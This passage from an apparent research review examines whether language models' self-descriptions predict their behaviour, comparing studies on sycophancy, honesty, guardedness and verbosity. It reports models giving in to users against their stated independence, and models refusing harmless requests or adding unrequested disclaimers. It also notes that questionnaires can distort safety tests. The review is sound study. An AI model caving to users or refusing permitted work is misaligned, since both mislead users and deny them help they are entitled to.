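Answering questions about its commitment to independent judgement apparently affects a model almost as an instruction would. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to users after answering such questions, but gave in most of the time without them. Their stated preferences stayed similar, so they no longer matched the models' behaviour. Even the Big Five Inventory, which does not mention deferring to users, reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the dilemmas in one conversation would make these models look far more independent than they are.

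The implicit bias result held after the separation because a model's bias is nearly the same in every conversation. Behaviour on this task correlated .98 between the two conversations, compared with −.02 for sycophancy.

Honesty seems to fall in between, with an average correlation of .53, but few models are close to that average. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven others were at .15 or below. Those three models reported confidence in the way they said they preferred, even when the questions were absent. For most of the others, the attitude items barely predicted behaviour.

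### Why personas steady the answers but not the behaviour

The changes to the system prompt and temperature give a model little reason to play a different character each time, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 short personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. They gave the model each persona in both the questionnaire conversation and the task conversation.

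The answers became more repeatable. The correlation between conversations rose from .01 to .61 for openness and from .53 to .67 for intention. But none of the nine models that had lost the relation between answers and behaviour regained it. The relation weakened for honesty, mostly in the models where it had been strongest.

One likely reason is that a persona contains more information about how someone would describe themselves than about what they would do in these tasks. A model can infer that a hobbyist potter who experiments with new techniques is open to new ideas, but it is much harder to infer how many cards the potter would turn over or whether they would give way in an argument about a moral dilemma. The researchers chose the personas for variety, so the experiment can't show whether more relevant personas would work.

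Han and colleagues' instruction to be agreeable was more relevant to sycophancy, but it also had little effect. However, the task recorded only the final answer, and an agreeable person might disagree kindly without changing their answer. Personas do change how models write, as Serapio-García and colleagues found with social media posts, and steering can change open-ended answers. The gap between self-description and behaviour may therefore be narrower for tone and wording than for choices.

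### Items written for language models

All these studies used questionnaires or theories designed for people. Models may describe themselves accurately, but "talkative" and "worries a lot" may be the wrong terms for how models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about habits known in language models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

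Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis of the 240 items that asked for agreement on a five-point scale produced five factors, based on 100 of those items. When Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, the congruence coefficients were at least .957, and the alphas were at least .93. Both halves came from the same models, so this shows that the answers are repeatable but doesn't show that another set of models would yield the same factors. Without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for the verbosity factor fell to .61.

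To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from 25 models, 2,500 in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on all five factors. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the full set, except for responses from their own developers' models. Contreras then averaged the scores for each model and correlated them across models.

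| Factor | What high scorers report | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, giving structured answers | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Staying within the request, withholding judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Caution, refusing ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
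| Boldness | Originality, confident opinions | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences for the self-reports to predict. Although the average human ratings were far from perfectly reliable, a perfect self-report would still have correlated with them at .55 to .78, depending on the factor.

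The mismatch between self-descriptions and human ratings is most informative for guardedness, because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

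Verbosity is a partial exception. The correlation between self-description and behaviour is .40, or .71 after correction for unreliable measurement, but the confidence interval for the .40 runs from −.18 to .70. Self-described verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (.12). It was more closely related to how often the model offered further help (.35), which makes sense because the items in this factor are largely about unrequested additions rather than length.

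For responsiveness, models' self-reports agreed much better with ratings from language models than with ratings from people, even after Contreras adjusted for length, formatting and exclamation marks. With only model judges, the responsiveness scale would have appeared to work, which is a reason for caution about using them. Models may have learned a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would influence both their self-descriptions and their ratings of other models. The difference was only just significant (*p* = .04) in one of five possible comparisons, so it needs replication.

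### What remains of the vocabulary objection

Contreras's result makes it hard to attribute the gap to human vocabulary, because the items describe model behaviour that people can observe. Averaging over 20 requests also partly addresses the objection that no broad trait predicts a single act.

Two other explanations remain possible. One is that the items are still broad, since "I tend to" covers every kind of conversation, whereas the Theory of Planned Behavior items name one task. The other is the questionnaire format. Contreras wrote 60 of the 300 items as short scenarios with four possible responses. These ranked the models quite differently from the agreement items meant to measure the same traits (an average correlation of −.07), so the agreement scale may mostly measure how a model answers this kind of questionnaire.

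The requests were also not ideal, because only four were meant to bring out each factor, and a model has little chance to show caution when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation. Self-reports correlated .35 with human ratings on the four requests aimed at guardedness. The correlation was −.42 on those aimed at responsiveness, but the human ratings there had a reliability of about zero. Neither correlation is dependable, though the one for guardedness suggests that a larger set of relevant requests could change the result.

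A sample of 25 models also limits conclusions about any single factor. A correlation has to exceed about .40 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would. The average correlation across all five factors is more precise. Its interval of −.07 to .18 rules out a moderate relation overall, but self-description could still be a useful predictor of verbosity and a weak predictor of boldness.

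These figures come from a corrected analysis. An earlier version failed to reverse-score some items, and its guardedness scores correlated −.42 with the correct ones. The correction removed an apparent success for guardedness but did not change the main conclusion.

### Variation within a model and between models

Kocielnik and colleagues' .40 and Contreras's .09 estimate different quantities, so they do not conflict. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly studied variation within each model, while Contreras averaged that variation away and compared models with each other. The invented figures below show how different the two results can be.

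| | Intention to take risks, in three settings | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 3, 4 | 14, 15, 16 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 |

Within each model, intention predicts the number of cards perfectly. But B has the higher average intention and turns over fewer cards, so anyone who used the questionnaire to pick the more cautious model would pick the wrong one. Within-model results help a developer tell whether a new prompt has changed a model's behaviour, but someone choosing between models needs the kind of comparison that Contreras made.

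Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports can also help with choosing a model, but their evidence is weak. Among their eleven models, those with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, as predicted, but this was one of eight pairings of trait and task. Another significant result, for openness and implicit bias, was the opposite of what they predicted. Their specific items can hardly test the idea because of how they are scored. A model that changes 80% of its answers conforms 80% to deferring and 20% to independence, which averages 50%, and a model that changes only 20% gets the same average.

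The two studies are most fairly compared using results from separate conversations, because Contreras never let a model see its questionnaire answers while it responded to users. On those results, the studies largely agree that self-descriptions are repeatable but don't predict behaviour for most models or factors. The remaining difference is that Kocielnik and colleagues found a few models whose stated attitude to honesty matched their behaviour very closely, which an average across 25 models could easily hide.

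More specific questions might still work for comparing models, but early evidence is discouraging. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete situations and tested 25 models on four traits. Even though the situations closely matched the statements, self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour. Some mismatches were reasonable, because a model that generally recommends considering another person's view may rightly advise against it when that view is harmful. A questionnaire item that named the situation would allow for such exceptions. Putting that item to 50 or more models, and measuring their behaviour in a separate conversation, would be a fairer test than either 2026 study could provide.
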